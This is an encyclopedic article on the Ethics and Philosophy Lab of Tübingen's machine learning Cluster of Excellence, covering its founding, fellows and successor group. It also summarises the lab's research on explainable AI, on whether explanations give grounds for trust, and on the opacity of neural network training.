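# The Ethics and Philosophy Lab of Tübingen's Machine Learning Cluster of Excellence

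## How the lab was set up, who worked there and what followed it

The Ethics and Philosophy Lab is a small group of philosophers at the University of Tübingen, in south-west Germany. It began work on 1 April 2019 as part of a larger research programme on machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from data instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Its members have asked what such systems know, if anything, and when a scientist or a doctor has good reason to rely on them. They have also studied what makes an explanation of a system's output useful, and what its users owe to the people it affects. The last fellowship the lab is known to have advertised ran to the end of 2025. In 2026 a new group that included a philosopher, an anthropologist and a legal scholar took up related questions in the same programme.

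### The cluster and its fourth research area

That programme is the Cluster of Excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science" (the cluster). Clusters of Excellence are large fixed-term grants from the German Research Foundation (DFG) to strengthen fields in which a university already competes internationally. According to the cluster's employer profile on the job site Academic Positions, the DFG supported 57 clusters in the round that started in 2019, with up to 50 million euros each over seven years. Ulrike von Luxburg, a computer scientist, and Philipp Berens, a neuroscientist, have been the Tübingen cluster's spokespersons.

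The DFG, which awarded the grant, gives the applicants' reasoning in its public entry, *EXC 2064*. Scientists had long used machine learning for isolated prediction problems. The applicants expected it to move into discovery itself, where it would help researchers choose hypotheses and experiments and draw general principles from the results. Much of the plan was therefore technical. Area A was to produce algorithms that find causal and other structure in data, Area B was to develop methods for estimating how uncertain a model is, and Area C was to build tools that let scientists understand and control every stage of the process.

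Area D covered the philosophy and ethics of machine learning in science. The case for it rested on the same expectation, that algorithms would come to play a central part in discovery. It would then no longer be obvious what counts as a discovery or what the scientist contributes to one. The applicants wanted philosophers to work on these questions while their colleagues built the algorithms. The cluster then created the lab and a senior professorship for the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn to support Area D, according to the University of Tübingen's *Philosophy and ethics of machine learning in science*.

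### The fellows and their questions

The lab started with three postdoctoral fellows on fixed-term contracts. The University of Tübingen's press release *Universität baut Forschung im Bereich Ethik und Künstliche Intelligenz aus* (May 2019) describes their research. Thilo Hagendorff worked on ethical problems of particular importance to society, such as discrimination by algorithms. Thomas Grote studied how responsibility is divided when an algorithm takes part in a decision. Eric Raidl worked on logic and epistemology, the theory of knowledge. A machine learning system in some sense represents knowledge, and he wanted to understand how that knowledge changes when new findings come in.

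Spohn and Regina Ammicht Quinn were mentors and also coordinated Area D. Ammicht Quinn is speaker of Tübingen's International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities, which works across all the university's faculties. Spohn came to Tübingen in January 2019 after professorships in Regensburg, Bielefeld and Konstanz. According to the University of Tübingen's *Mentors*, he had worked on how to infer causes from statistical data and how to model uncertainty. This work was unusually close, for a philosopher, to the technical work in Areas A and B. The lab's contact person in 2019 was Berens, the neuroscientist. He and Grote went on to write a series of papers together on machine learning in medicine, so at least in this case, philosophers and scientists did collaborate as the plan had promised.

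The lab was one of several new ventures. In the same press release, the University of Tübingen described an endowed professorship for Reinhard Kahle, whose first theme was responsibility in AI. One of Kahle's projects dealt with how to divide responsibility for a program's decisions among programmers, clients, suppliers and users. This was very close to Grote's original question, but Grote's own work soon moved to other topics. Grote's publication list runs from a 2020 paper with Berens on the ethics of algorithmic decisions in healthcare to several papers in 2023 and 2024 on robustness and reliability. One 2024 title refers to the "methodological priority of epistemology over ethics" in healthcare.

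The lab's membership changed. The University of Tübingen's *Veranstaltungen des Clusters*, an archive of the cluster's events, still lists Hagendorff as a workshop organiser in November 2021. The university's page about the lab, which must be later, names the fellows as Grote, Raidl and Markus Ahlers. According to the university's *Markus Ahlers*, he has degrees in computer science and the philosophy of science, and studies the social and political significance of algorithmic systems. He probably filled the last fellowship that the lab is known to have advertised. In the university's *Research Fellow at the Ethics & Philosophy Lab*, the cluster asked for someone with a focus on ethics, and applications closed in April 2023. Ahlers came from Hannover to give a talk in Tübingen in June 2023, and by July 2024 he was speaking at the cluster's annual conference as a member of the cluster.

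The lab also had doctoral students and guests, some of whom came through AITE, a project on trust and explanation in AI run jointly with Ammicht Quinn's centre. Heather Champion, a doctoral student who works on what counts as novelty when machine learning contributes to science, writes in her *Research Profile* that she came as a guest researcher with funding from the German Academic Exchange Service.

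### What the lab set out to do

The University of Tübingen lists two sets of questions for the lab. The first is ethical and covers the responsibility of researchers and developers, fairness and transparency in automated decisions, the place of ethics in technical research, and the effects of machine learning on society. The second, from epistemology and the philosophy of science, covers what machines learn, how they learn it, and what people can learn from them. The broader question of how far AI extends what a society knows underlies both. The lab also intended to address the public through the media and educational institutions.

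These aims did not include work on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. The lab's fellows mostly wrote about models that predict a diagnosis, a risk or a scientific quantity, and about the institutions that use those predictions. Aydin Mohseni, a visitor from Carnegie Mellon University, gave a talk at a lab conference in 2024 on alignment as a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for the difficulty of getting someone to act on another's behalf.

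In the 2023 advertisement, the University of Tübingen described the lab's aim somewhat more narrowly than before, as the study of ethical questions that arise when *scientists* use AI. This wording is closer to Area D, although the examples, such as fairness in automated decisions, stayed the same.

### Genin's group and the conference series

A second philosophy group worked in the same building, and outsiders can easily mistake its papers for the lab's. In July 2020 Konstantin Genin joined the cluster as head of an independent research group called "Epistemology and Ethics of Machine Learning". Genin had trained in mathematics, logic and philosophy, and used topology to study how hard different statistical problems are.

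His group thought that ethics and method depend on each other. The usual view is that ethics limits method, because nobody should perform an unethical experiment. The University of Tübingen's *Epistemology and Ethics of Machine Learning*, the group's statement of purpose, adds that ethical judgments can depend on method. If a trial would expose patients to some risk, for example, whether it is ethical depends partly on whether researchers could learn the same thing, about as reliably, from existing data. That is a technical question about causal inference, and statisticians disagree about the answer. Similarly, a verdict on an algorithm's fairness depends on how the algorithm trades off competing definitions of fairness. On this view, a methodological advance can change what is ethically permissible.

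Grote came to a similar position from the other side. He and Genin wrote several papers together, including one on randomised trials of medical AI and one, with Emily Sullivan, on reliability. Spohn, who co-supervised Genin's doctoral student Sebastian Zezulka, was another link. But Genin led his own group, so a paper by Genin and Zezulka alone is not the lab's work.

The two groups worked together most visibly on a conference series, "Philosophy of Science Meets Machine Learning", or PhilML. Grote had run an online workshop on the philosophy of medical AI in October 2020, and he organised the first PhilML with Hagendorff and Raidl in November 2021. They wanted to know whether machine learning changes scientific inquiry itself, and they invited machine learning researchers as well as philosophers. The conference was held again in each of the next three years. Genin and Zezulka were among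 the organisers in 2023, together with Timo Freiesleben, another philosopher who wrote with Grote. By 2024 the lab and Genin's group were formally running the conference together, with a workshop for graduate students the day before.

The programmes roughly show how the field's interests moved. In 2021, ten of the 22 talks had explanation, explainable AI or opacity in the title. In 2024, only one of 20 did, or two if a talk on transparency is included. Four of the 2024 talks were about large language models or foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that many applications are now built on, and the organisers had added public policy to the list of topics. Titles are a crude measure, and the organisers had also changed, but the shift fits the turn in Grote's own writing from ethics and explanation towards reliability. The University of Tübingen's archive lists no PhilML for 2025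 or 2026.

### The change of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the DFG renewed the cluster's grant for another seven years, as one of 70 clusters in the new round. The University of Tübingen's announcement, *We Made It* (2025), acknowledges that machine learning methods still have weaknesses in their reliability, robustness and interpretability. These were by then central topics for the philosophers, and the cluster made better methods a goal of its second phase, which began in January 2026. According to attempto online's *University of Tübingen's six clusters of excellence get down to work* (2026), the cluster was also hiring three professors, one of them to work where machine learning meets philosophy and ethics.

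Meanwhile the cluster had begun to recruit for a Norms and Practices Lab, whose remit is to study how machine learning changes the norms and practices of science. The posts were open to applicants from philosophy, law, cultural anthropology or qualitative social science, according to the University of Tübingen's advertisement, *Postdoctoral Researcher in anthropology, law, science and technology studies, ethics, or philosophy*, which closed on 30 November 2025. The cluster suggested projects such as studying how standards of evidence shift within a discipline, tracing which laws and scientific habits govern a dataset as it is reused, or examining measures such as those for algorithmic fairness from several disciplines at once.

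The new posts differ from the old fellowships most obviously in method. A philosopher can analyse the concept of reliability from published papers, whereas an anthropologist observes what people in a laboratory treat as reliable. The new posts also offer better terms, running for six years with an evaluation after three, while anyone taking the 2023 fellowship could count on less than three years in total.

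The first three researchers are Miguel Gómez Hernández, an anthropologist, Nora Lindemann, a philosopher, and Ludovica Paseri, a legal scholar. All three had spoken at the cluster's February 2026 symposium, "Norms and Practices of Machine Learning in Science". *Follow the People, not Technology* (Bioly and Filippidou, 2026) profiled Gómez Hernández in August, when he had started but the other two had not yet arrived. His doctoral research compared older people's ideas of their future with technology to what developers expected of them. In Tübingen he plans to ask scientists about the hopes, anxieties and risks they associate with machine learning, and then to turn to applied fields. He is particularly interested in farming, because so much of a farmer's knowledge comes through touch and habit. Judging by their symposium talks, Lindemann may work on what automation does to scientific knowledge,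 and Paseri on data governance and the public interest in European science.

The new lab appears to be a successor to the Ethics and Philosophy Lab. The older lab's last known fellowship was due to end on 31 December 2025, the second phase began the next day, and the new lab covers much of what Area D was for. But this is an inference. The university did not mention the older lab in the job advertisement or in its announcements of the second phase, and the cluster is not known to have announced that it closed or renamed it. There is also slight evidence against a succession. In late August 2026 the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *Joachim Stein* still listed the Ethics and Philosophy Lab as Stein's affiliation, though the page is undated and such pages are often out of date. The old remit may also have been split, with the study of scientific practice going to the new lab and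 some of the philosophy to the new professor.

Several of the lab's members have moved elsewhere. Grote is now at the Technical University of Nuremberg, in the group of Claire Vernade, a machine learning researcher who was also previously in the Tübingen cluster. Genin is an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of Utah. Ahlers's current position is unclear. The University of Tübingen lists an office for him in the cluster's building, but its profile of Grote still lists the same room, so the entry for Ahlers may be out of date.

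Raidl is the main source of continuity. In October 2025 he helped organise a workshop in Stuttgart as the lab's principal investigator. The Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, which supports his project with Miriam Klopotek on the complexity of machine learning, lists him at the cluster. He is a *Privatdozent* (PD), someone who has completed the German postdoctoral qualification for university teaching but does not necessarily hold a professorship. The academy's *Complexity Reduction, Explainability, and Interpretability (KEI)* gives his title as "Assistant Professor", which appears to be a mistranslation, since the academy calls him "PD Dr." elsewhere on its site.

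## Explaining a model's decisions to the people they affect

Much of the lab's work on explanation came out of AITE (Artificial Intelligence, Trustworthiness and Explainability), a project it ran with the university's ethics centre from November 2020 to October 2023. The University of Tübingen's project description, *Artificial Intelligence, Trustworthiness & Explainability*, starts with an image classifier that outputs "this is a train". The output alone does not show whether the classifier detected the train or only the rails.

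AITE had one subproject on what an account of a model's output must achieve to count as an explanation, one on when somebody morally owes somebody else an explanation, and one on whether explanations give people grounds for trusting a system. According to the University of Tübingen, the researchers wanted to turn their answers into proposals that engineers and institutions could act on.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) presents the project's most pointed result, which was negative. The paper examines explanations that a separate algorithm computes after a model has been trained. Raidl was the only one of its four authors who was a fellow of the lab. The others are the computer scientists Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg and the legal scholar Michèle Finck, all at Tübingen.

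### When the explainer has opposing interests

"Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts" distinguishes two situations in which people ask for explanations. In a cooperative situation, everyone wants the same thing from the explanation, as when a developer looks for bugs or a company builds a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial situation, interests conflict. For example, if a bank refuses a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination, the bank has to explain its decision to someone who may use the explanation against it.

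With an explanation, the applicant might contest the refusal, change something and apply again, or come to trust the bank's system. All of these depend on the explanation being true. A false one could lead her to change the wrong thing, or keep her from seeing what she could have challenged.

A complicated model's decision, however, usually has no single true explanation. One reason is that the explanation algorithm has access only to the recorded features and the prediction function, the rule from inputs to outputs that the model learned. If smoking caused a patient's illness but nobody recorded smoking, the algorithm may attribute the illness to age instead. Even with perfect records, there is no mathematically unique way to divide the output of a complicated function among its inputs. LIME, a widely used method, approximates the function near the person's data with a much simpler one.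 SHAP, named after the Shapley values of game theory, compares the person with a reference population. Counterfactual methods look for a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher. All three methods are reasonable, but they can give different answers.

The bank chooses the explanation algorithm, its settings, the prediction function (several may be about equally accurate) and, for methods such as SHAP, the reference data. It can defend a wide range of choices for each, so it can, without lying, compare the resulting explanations and pick one that gives the applicant nothing to contest.

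The authors doubt that an outside examiner could prevent this. To check that the explanations match the model at all, the examiner must be able to query the model. But an examiner with that access can ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. Access to the source code and training data would allow more tests, but it would still not provide a correct explanation to compare with the bank's.

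This last step works better for some questions than for others. The bank's explanations do add nothing when the question is whether the model treats two groups differently. But the applicant wants to know why she was refused, and she cannot learn that from a clean audit. The examiner could find out by entering her data again with a higher income or a different postcode, but that amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, and insist only that the examiner design and run them. They therefore object mainly to the bank's control of the explanation. A regulator could reduce that control by prescribing one algorithm, its settings and the reference data, although the bank would still choose the prediction function.

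### What the experiments found

To see how much choice there is in practice, the authors trained standard models on five public datasets with 8 to 30 features per case. They then applied common explanation packages, using the recommended settings where available. The table gives the main comparisons from four of the datasets. DiCE is a counterfactual method that can also produce feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the output.

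| Data | Models and test accuracy | What the authors found |
|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income (US census, 12 features) | Gradient boosted tree, 87% | For the same person, SHAP gave age a large share in the prediction, while DiCE gave capital gains the largest |
| German Credit (20 features) | Gradient boosted tree, 76%; logistic regression, 74% | More than 100 counterfactual explanations existed for each person; fewer than half of those for the tree also worked for logistic regression |
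| Diabetes (10 features) | Linear regression, 71%; random forest, 74% | The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP attributions could differ even where they agreed |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer (30 features) | Linear regression, 96%; the same method trained on random labels, 36% | The SHAP attributions of the two models were hard to tell apart |

The breast cancer result is the most worrying of these, because a doctor who saw only the attributions could hardly have told whether the model had learned anything about cancer.

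The counterfactual results are counts, but the evidence on feature attributions is less precise. The authors compared bar charts by eye and gave no overall measure of disagreement. For one pair of charts, from SHAP and LIME on Californian census data, they only ask the reader whether the two are similar or different. They chose the charts in the main text from the first cases in each test set and printed the first six in a supplement, so readers can judge the selection. They did not study whether any real bank exploits this freedom.

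All of these figures describe 2022 software on small tables of data, and they are not error rates for current methods. The argument requires only that several defensible methods disagree, and a few lines of arithmetic can show this without any data.

### What the law asks for

The legal part of the paper concerns two European Union legal texts, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the draft AI Act. The GDPR requires organisations that make automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". It mentions a right "to obtain an explanation" only in a recital, a part of the preamble that does not bind in the same way as the articles. The draft AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output, but "users" meant the organisations deploying the systems, such as the bank in the loan case.

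Bordt and colleagues concluded that EU law contained no general right to an explanation, and that legislators had left open whether explanation was a duty in itself or one of several ways to provide transparency. They wanted the final AI Act to settle this. If the law demanded explanations in a strong sense, organisations would have to use models simple enough to read directly for high-risk decisions, because only post-hoc explanations were available for complex models. If explanation was only one way to provide transparency, direct testing would often be a better one. They expected simple models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them in adversarial conditions.

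The law has since become more definite. In its SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the right to an explanation to certain preparatory decisions, as an article in DCSP (2025) describes. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment followed in February 2025. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person can now demand an account of how their data led to the result, and the account must be good enough for them to check and contest that result. Article 86 of the final AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk systems.

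These changes answer part of what the Tübingen authors asked, but they also make their objection more pressing, because they think an explanation chosen by the other side is least suitable for contesting a decision. The DCSP article similarly says the 2025 judgment moves the right towards "a procedural sedative", meaning that people may feel reassured by information that does not help them contest anything. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) is more hopeful about Article 86 but finds it weak on enforcement and accountability. Engelfriet, in *An Uninterpretable Right*, considers such rights misleading because legal and machine reasoning are too different for the kind of explanation lawyers expect.

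Philosophers disagree about whether people have a moral right to an explanation. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Grote lists a paper with N. Paulo called "A Minimalist Account of the Right to Explanation", which, judging by its title, accepts a weaker version of the right. Within AITE, Oliver Buchholz and Karoline Reinhardt addressed the question in "XAI: On Explainability and the Obligation to Explain". The 2022 argument is compatible with any of these positions, because it concerns what one kind of explanation can achieve. A bank might still owe the applicant a justification, meaning reasons that show the refusal was right by stated standards, even if nobody can say how the model arrived at it.

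### Explanations as statistics

Three of the four authors later asked a more basic question: what kind of thing does an explanation algorithm produce? Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, answer that it produces a statistic. A mean reduces a large dataset to one number, and an explanation algorithm likewise reduces a complicated function to a few numbers. Formally, a statistic of a function is a map

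$$(f,\mathcal{D},x)\;\longmapsto\;F(f,\mathcal{D},x)\in\mathbb{R}^k.$$

An explanation is defined here as a procedure that takes a function $f$ with $d$ inputs, a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over the data and one data point $x$, and returns a vector of $k$ numbers. For a feature attribution, $k$ equals $d$, with one number for each feature. The definition is deliberately broad, so error rates, fairness measures and useless explanations also satisfy it.

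The paper therefore adds the test that a statistic must "have an interpretation", meaning that it formalises an intuitive concept and that its relationship to that concept is clear. Nobody can strictly prove this, since an intuitive concept has no formal definition, but there are good ways to argue for it. One is convergence, as when several mathematicians tried to define what it means for a problem to be computable and their definitions turned out to be equivalent. Another is derivation, which starts from properties any acceptable definition must have and shows that only one candidate has them all.

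Counterfactual explanations pass. They answer the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?", and it is clear what they leave out, since an answer for one person need not hold for the next. Feature attributions are supposed to show which features were important to a prediction. Here the authors find divergence instead of convergence: the methods give very different results, so they cannot all formalise the same concept. SHAP is the best-known case. It gives feature $i$ the value

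$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}w(S)\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],\qquad w(S)=\frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!}.$$

Here $S$ runs over every set of features that leaves out $i$, and $s$ is the number of features in $S$. The term $v(S)$ is the expected output of $f$ under the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ when only the person's features in $S$ are known.

Suppose the person's features become known one at a time. The bracket is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ becomes known after the features in $S$. The weight $w(S)$ is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is therefore the average of this change over all orders.

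The formula doesn't fully specify how to treat the features that are still unknown. One version, interventional SHAP, fills them in from background data. For an example that is not from the paper, suppose we want to explain why $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ outputs 1 at the point $(1,1)$.

The first case uses the background $(0,0)$, where the output is 0. Setting one feature to 1 leaves the product at 0, and setting the other then raises it to 1, so the feature set last gets all the credit. Each feature is last in one of the two orders, so SHAP gives $(1/2, 1/2)$.

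If the background is instead $(1,0)$, the output there is also 0. The first feature already has the value 1, so setting it to 1 changes nothing in either order. Setting the second feature raises the output from 0 to 1 in both orders, so SHAP gives $(0, 1)$.

The first feature has gone from half the credit to none, although the function and the person are the same and both calculations are correct. Bordt and colleagues found the same effect in 2022 with an artificial dataset of two groups. When they compared a person with the whole dataset instead of only the person's own group, almost all of the credit moved from one feature to the other.

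The example also shows why its derivation alone does not justify SHAP. Shapley values are the only ones with certain attractive properties, but this holds only after someone has decided how to handle the unknown features. Still, each of the two results has a definite meaning. The first compares the person with someone who has neither feature, and the second with someone who has only the first feature. The mean and the median also differ, and Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg themselves treat both as useful and well understood. Differing results show that "important" has several meanings, but they do not show that the methods are meaningless. Their case is stronger as a criticism of practice. Researchers publish new attribution methods without saying what question they are meant to answer, and users then supply their own. Some assume, for example, that a model must be fair if a protected characteristic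 gets an attribution of zero. People often misread p-values in this way too, even though p-values have a clear meaning.

The later paper is more critical of feature attributions than the earlier one. In 2022 the authors expected post-hoc explanations to be useful wherever people share a goal, including in science. But a number without a clear meaning can mislead an honest scientist as easily as a loan applicant, and the later paper warns particularly about users from other disciplines.

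The later paper is more favorable to counterfactual explanations, presenting them as a method that people can understand without special training. But the earlier objection still holds, because a clear question can have many correct answers. Suppose a bank approves a loan whenever $x_1x_2$ exceeds one half, and take the person at $(1,1)$ again. The smallest change that would have led to a refusal depends on how distance is measured. If distance means the sum of the changes, the answer is to halve either number. If it means the straight-line distance, the answer is to lower both to about 0.71. The bank could defend any of these answers. Both papers hold that anyone auditing a model for fairness should measure fairness directly.

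### Choosing a method by its purpose

Buchholz, who worked on AITE, gives the users of explanations a larger role. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) starts from a principle about rational inquiry: people who want to know or understand something ought to adopt certain means if and only if those means further that end. Anyone choosing a method (the instrument) must therefore say what it should explain (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder) and why (the goal).

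The right explanation depends on what the stakeholder wants explained and what her goal is, as well as on who she is. A loan applicant with no training in machine learning probably wants to know why her details led to a refusal, and a description of the model's internal workings would not help her. An applicant with a technical interest may ask about both and so need two different explanations. Buchholz thinks that counterfactual explanations are suitable for contesting a decision but not for planning how to get a better one next time. They describe how the model's output changes with its inputs but ignore causal relations in the world, so an applicant who acts on them may still not get the loan.

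Buchholz's account is close to the demand by Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg that each method should answer a specific question. It fits less well with the 2022 paper, which denies that an applicant can rely on the bank's counterfactual explanations to contest its decision. The two conflict because Buchholz's account includes the person who receives the explanation but not the person who provides it. He cites the 2022 paper in a note as evidence that the relation between these two people also matters, but he does not build that relation into the account. He also expects that several instruments will usually suit the same end, however precisely one describes it, so a bank could follow his principle and still pick the suitable explanation most convenient for itself. The account does help with legislation, because if a law does not state what end its transparency rules serve, nobody can tell which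 explanations satisfy them.

### Whether explanations give grounds for trust

AITE's third question concerned the explainability-trust hypothesis, the idea that explaining a system's outputs fosters trust in it. Bordt and colleagues trace its appeal to an analogy with human experts. When an expert's decision surprises us, we ask for the reasons and compare them with what we know about good decisions, and our trust grows if the reasons hold up over time. But this works only if we can test the explanations, and if the expert expects to deal with us again and would lose by misleading us. Neither condition is met when a bank sends someone a single letter with an explanation they cannot check.

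Sara Blanco and Reinhardt worked on this question within AITE. Reinhardt published "Trust and Trustworthiness in AI Ethics" in 2022. According to the project's publication list, Blanco returned to the hypothesis several times, including in "Trust and Explainable AI: Promises and Limitations" in 2022 and in a later manuscript on the hypothesis's limitations. The title of her 2023 article in Spanish calls the link between explainability and reliability questionable.

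Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg are sceptical for a different reason. They think trust is too broad a concept for any single statistic to capture, and that human and algorithmic explanations are only superficially alike. Even if they are right, an explanation could make people *feel* more trust, which would be a problem whenever the system did not deserve it. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a summary for the general public, Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022) warn that a plausible explanation may protect the developer from challenge. People also come to trust an expert whose predictions keep turning out correct, and a model can build up such a record even if nobody can explain its outputs.

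## How networks learn and when their predictions are reliable

The lab's questions about knowledge begin with what machines learn and how. In *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, Buchholz and Raidl (2022) think that a network learns partly by discarding one candidate rule after another during training. They compare this to the philosopher Karl Popper's view of science as conjecture and refutation. They think it is a central part of learning that is missing from the usual account, in which algorithms work by induction, inferring a general rule from past examples. AITE funded both authors, and the cluster's grant also supported Raidl.

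### Training as conjecture and refutation

Popper concluded that science advances by refuting hypotheses, because one white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black, while no number of black ravens can prove it. He thought that after each refutation scientists should move to the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, because simple hypotheses are easier to refute. Imre Lakatos, who built on Popper's work, objected that instruments can fail and that scientists can often save a theory by adjusting a side assumption. In his version, which Buchholz and Raidl use, scientists reject a theory only once they have a better one.

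A neural network is a function made of many simple units, with a number called a weight on each connection between them. Engineers first fix the architecture, meaning the units and their connections, and training then sets the weights. Each setting of the weights gives a different prediction function $h$, whose average error on $n$ training examples is

$$R_n(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big).$$

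Here $\ell$ measures how far the prediction for $x_i$ is from the correct answer $y_i$. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the error fastest, a procedure called gradient descent.

Buchholz and Raidl treat the function at step $k$ as a hypothesis and the next function as a rival, which replaces it if its average loss over all the examples is lower, $R_n(h_{k+1})<R_n(h_k)$. The network's architecture corresponds to the background knowledge that scientists leave unquestioned during an experiment, such as the optics of their telescope. Popper also required a "reproducible effect" before anyone gives up a hypothesis, but he did not define the term. The average loss serves as a definition because a single mislabelled example will rarely decide the comparison.

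The last parallel concerns simplicity and is meant to explain why large networks often predict new cases well even though they fit their training data almost perfectly. These networks have so many weights that they can fit almost anything, including random noise. Classical theory measures this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. According to this theory, a very flexible class will fit chance patterns in the sample and then predict badly.

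Buchholz and Raidl's answer is implicit regularisation. Gradient descent tends to arrive at small weights, many of them zero, so parts of the network hardly affect the output. The resulting function is less complex than the architecture allows, even though simplicity is not an explicit goal of the training. The VC dimension does not capture this because it describes the whole class of functions rather than the one that training selects.

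The authors concede that the comparison is imperfect. Scientists design new experiments to test a hypothesis hard, whereas a network usually works through a fixed dataset by routine. They suggest that engineers could learn from Popper and keep giving a network new, deliberately difficult data.

Another difference, harder to accommodate, is that ordinary gradient descent adopts new weights without first comparing them with the old ones, so the error sometimes goes up. Refutation therefore describes the general trend of training better than it describes any single step. Popper also valued simple hypotheses because they are easy to refute, and Buchholz and Raidl do not show that functions with small weights are easy to refute. Implicit regularisation provides most of the explanation in their account, and it would explain just as much without Popper. As they acknowledge, mathematicians had explained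 it only in special cases and disagreed about which kind of simplicity gradient descent favours.

### Why training is hard to understand

By 2026 Raidl was treating implicit regularisation as something that itself needs explaining. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl 2026) lists it among several surprising phenomena of training, along with grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

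They call the failure to understand such phenomena learning opacity. It concerns how the weights change during training and what effects this has, from the path of a single weight to the speed of the whole process. Prediction opacity, which most earlier work addressed, is not knowing which real-world patterns the trained network has encoded. Reducing one need not reduce the other. For example, being able to interpret single neurons in a trained network would reduce prediction opacity without explaining how training produced them.

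The paper belongs to KEI, Raidl's project with the physicist Miriam Klopotek, who leads a junior research group in Stuttgart. According to the University of Tübingen's *In search of explainable and interpretable machine learning with philosophy and physics*, the project began in April 2024 and runs for three years. Its working hypothesis, according to the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, is that machine learning is opaque because it is complex and parts of the learning process are hard to understand. The remedy would be a simplification that keeps what matters, like those physicists use for systems of very many particles. On the physics side, Weinmann and Klopotek have studied how networks learn from data on the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism.

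Stein and Raidl's own borrowing from physics is to describe training as a dynamical system, in which a rule carries a state forward in time. The state is the full list of weights $w$, the training data are the context, and the update rule is the law of motion:

$$w^{(n+1)}=w^{(n)}-\epsilon\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}\big(w^{(n)},x,y\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_w\mathcal{L}$ contains the slope of the error with respect to every weight, for the current example $(x,y)$. The learning rate $\epsilon$ sets the size of each update to the weights. Stein and Raidl find that training, like a typical complex system in nature, is sensitive to its starting point, contains feedback and depends on its surroundings.

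Even in very simple systems, a small change in the starting point can greatly change the result. Biologists model the size of a population from one generation to the next with the rule $x_{n+1}=rx_n(1-x_n)$. With $r=4$, the value after ten steps is about 0.53 if the starting value is 0.51, but about 0.996 if it is 0.52.

A network's exact initial weights matter less than the probability distribution from which engineers draw them. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by He and colleagues (2015) in which a network converged with one bell-shaped distribution but not with another that differed in a single parameter. In a study by Glorot and Bengio (2010), a similar change moved the error on test data by up to about 12 percentage points. Stein and Raidl grant that this counts as sensitivity only if changing the parameter is a small change, which is debatable because it affects all the weights at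 once.

A meteorologist can never measure the starting state of the weather exactly, so she can hardly confirm that her model is right. Researchers who train networks can read every weight and know the update rule, but they lack *pragmatic understanding*, the ability to foresee the broad effects of a choice without exact calculation and to steer the process accordingly. For example, they often have to guess at a good distribution for the starting weights. This assessment may be too pessimistic, because Glorot and Bengio traced slow training to saturated units, whose output barely changes when their input does, and their study produced a recipe for initial weights that engineers still use.

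Feedback arises because every weight affects the gradient, and the gradient determines the next change to every weight. Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey, where each hunt changes the populations and the populations affect the next hunt. They suggest that such loops may be why nobody has a workable theory of how the individual weights of a realistic network evolve. Researchers run experiments instead, so their conclusions are subject to the weaknesses of statistical inference. Stein and Raidl cite Herrmann and colleagues (2024), who found that experimenters in machine learning often favour the result they hope for, leave key concepts undefined and overstate what their statistical tests show.

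But feedback alone cannot be the obstacle. Take a single weight with the error $\tfrac12 aw^2$. The gradient is $aw$, so each step multiplies the weight by $1-\epsilon a$, and after $n$ steps

$$w^{(n)}=(1-\epsilon a)^n\,w^{(0)}.$$

The weight determines the gradient, which determines the next weight, yet a one-line formula describes the whole process. Linear regression with thousands of weights has a similar solution. Training becomes hard to understand when this feedback combines with the nonlinear units of a real network, so Stein and Raidl's first two sources of opacity are harder to separate than their presentation suggests.

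Both the content and the order of the training data affect what a network learns. Bengio and colleagues (2009) trained a network to recognise shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then switching to more varied ones. How well the network later generalised depended on when they switched. Koh and Liang (2017) altered one training image so slightly that no one could see the difference, and the network trained on it changed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Nobody could have foreseen this by looking at the data. Koh and Liang foresaw it because they had computed which alteration would have this effect, but that is not pragmatic understanding in Stein and Raidl's sense.

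In biology, dependence on surroundings also makes explanations less general, because a law that holds in one environment may fail in another. Stein and Raidl leave open whether the same is true of training neural networks. They know of no study that has tested whether an explanation of a training phenomenon still holds when the data change.

### Whether the opacity is permanent

Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", because the three properties are fundamental to how networks learn and removing them would change the learning itself. They add that the search for ways to reduce opacity might be "a pipe dream" unless researchers build interpretable algorithms from the outset.

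This conclusion needs a further premise. They define opacity as a lack of understanding, so it depends on the people who study training as well as on the training. Those people could come to understand training even if the property that makes it opaque is permanent. In their own example, feedback makes it hopeless to follow each predator and prey animal with a formula, but they note that researchers can describe the two populations mathematically. They recommend looking for a similarly coarse description of training.

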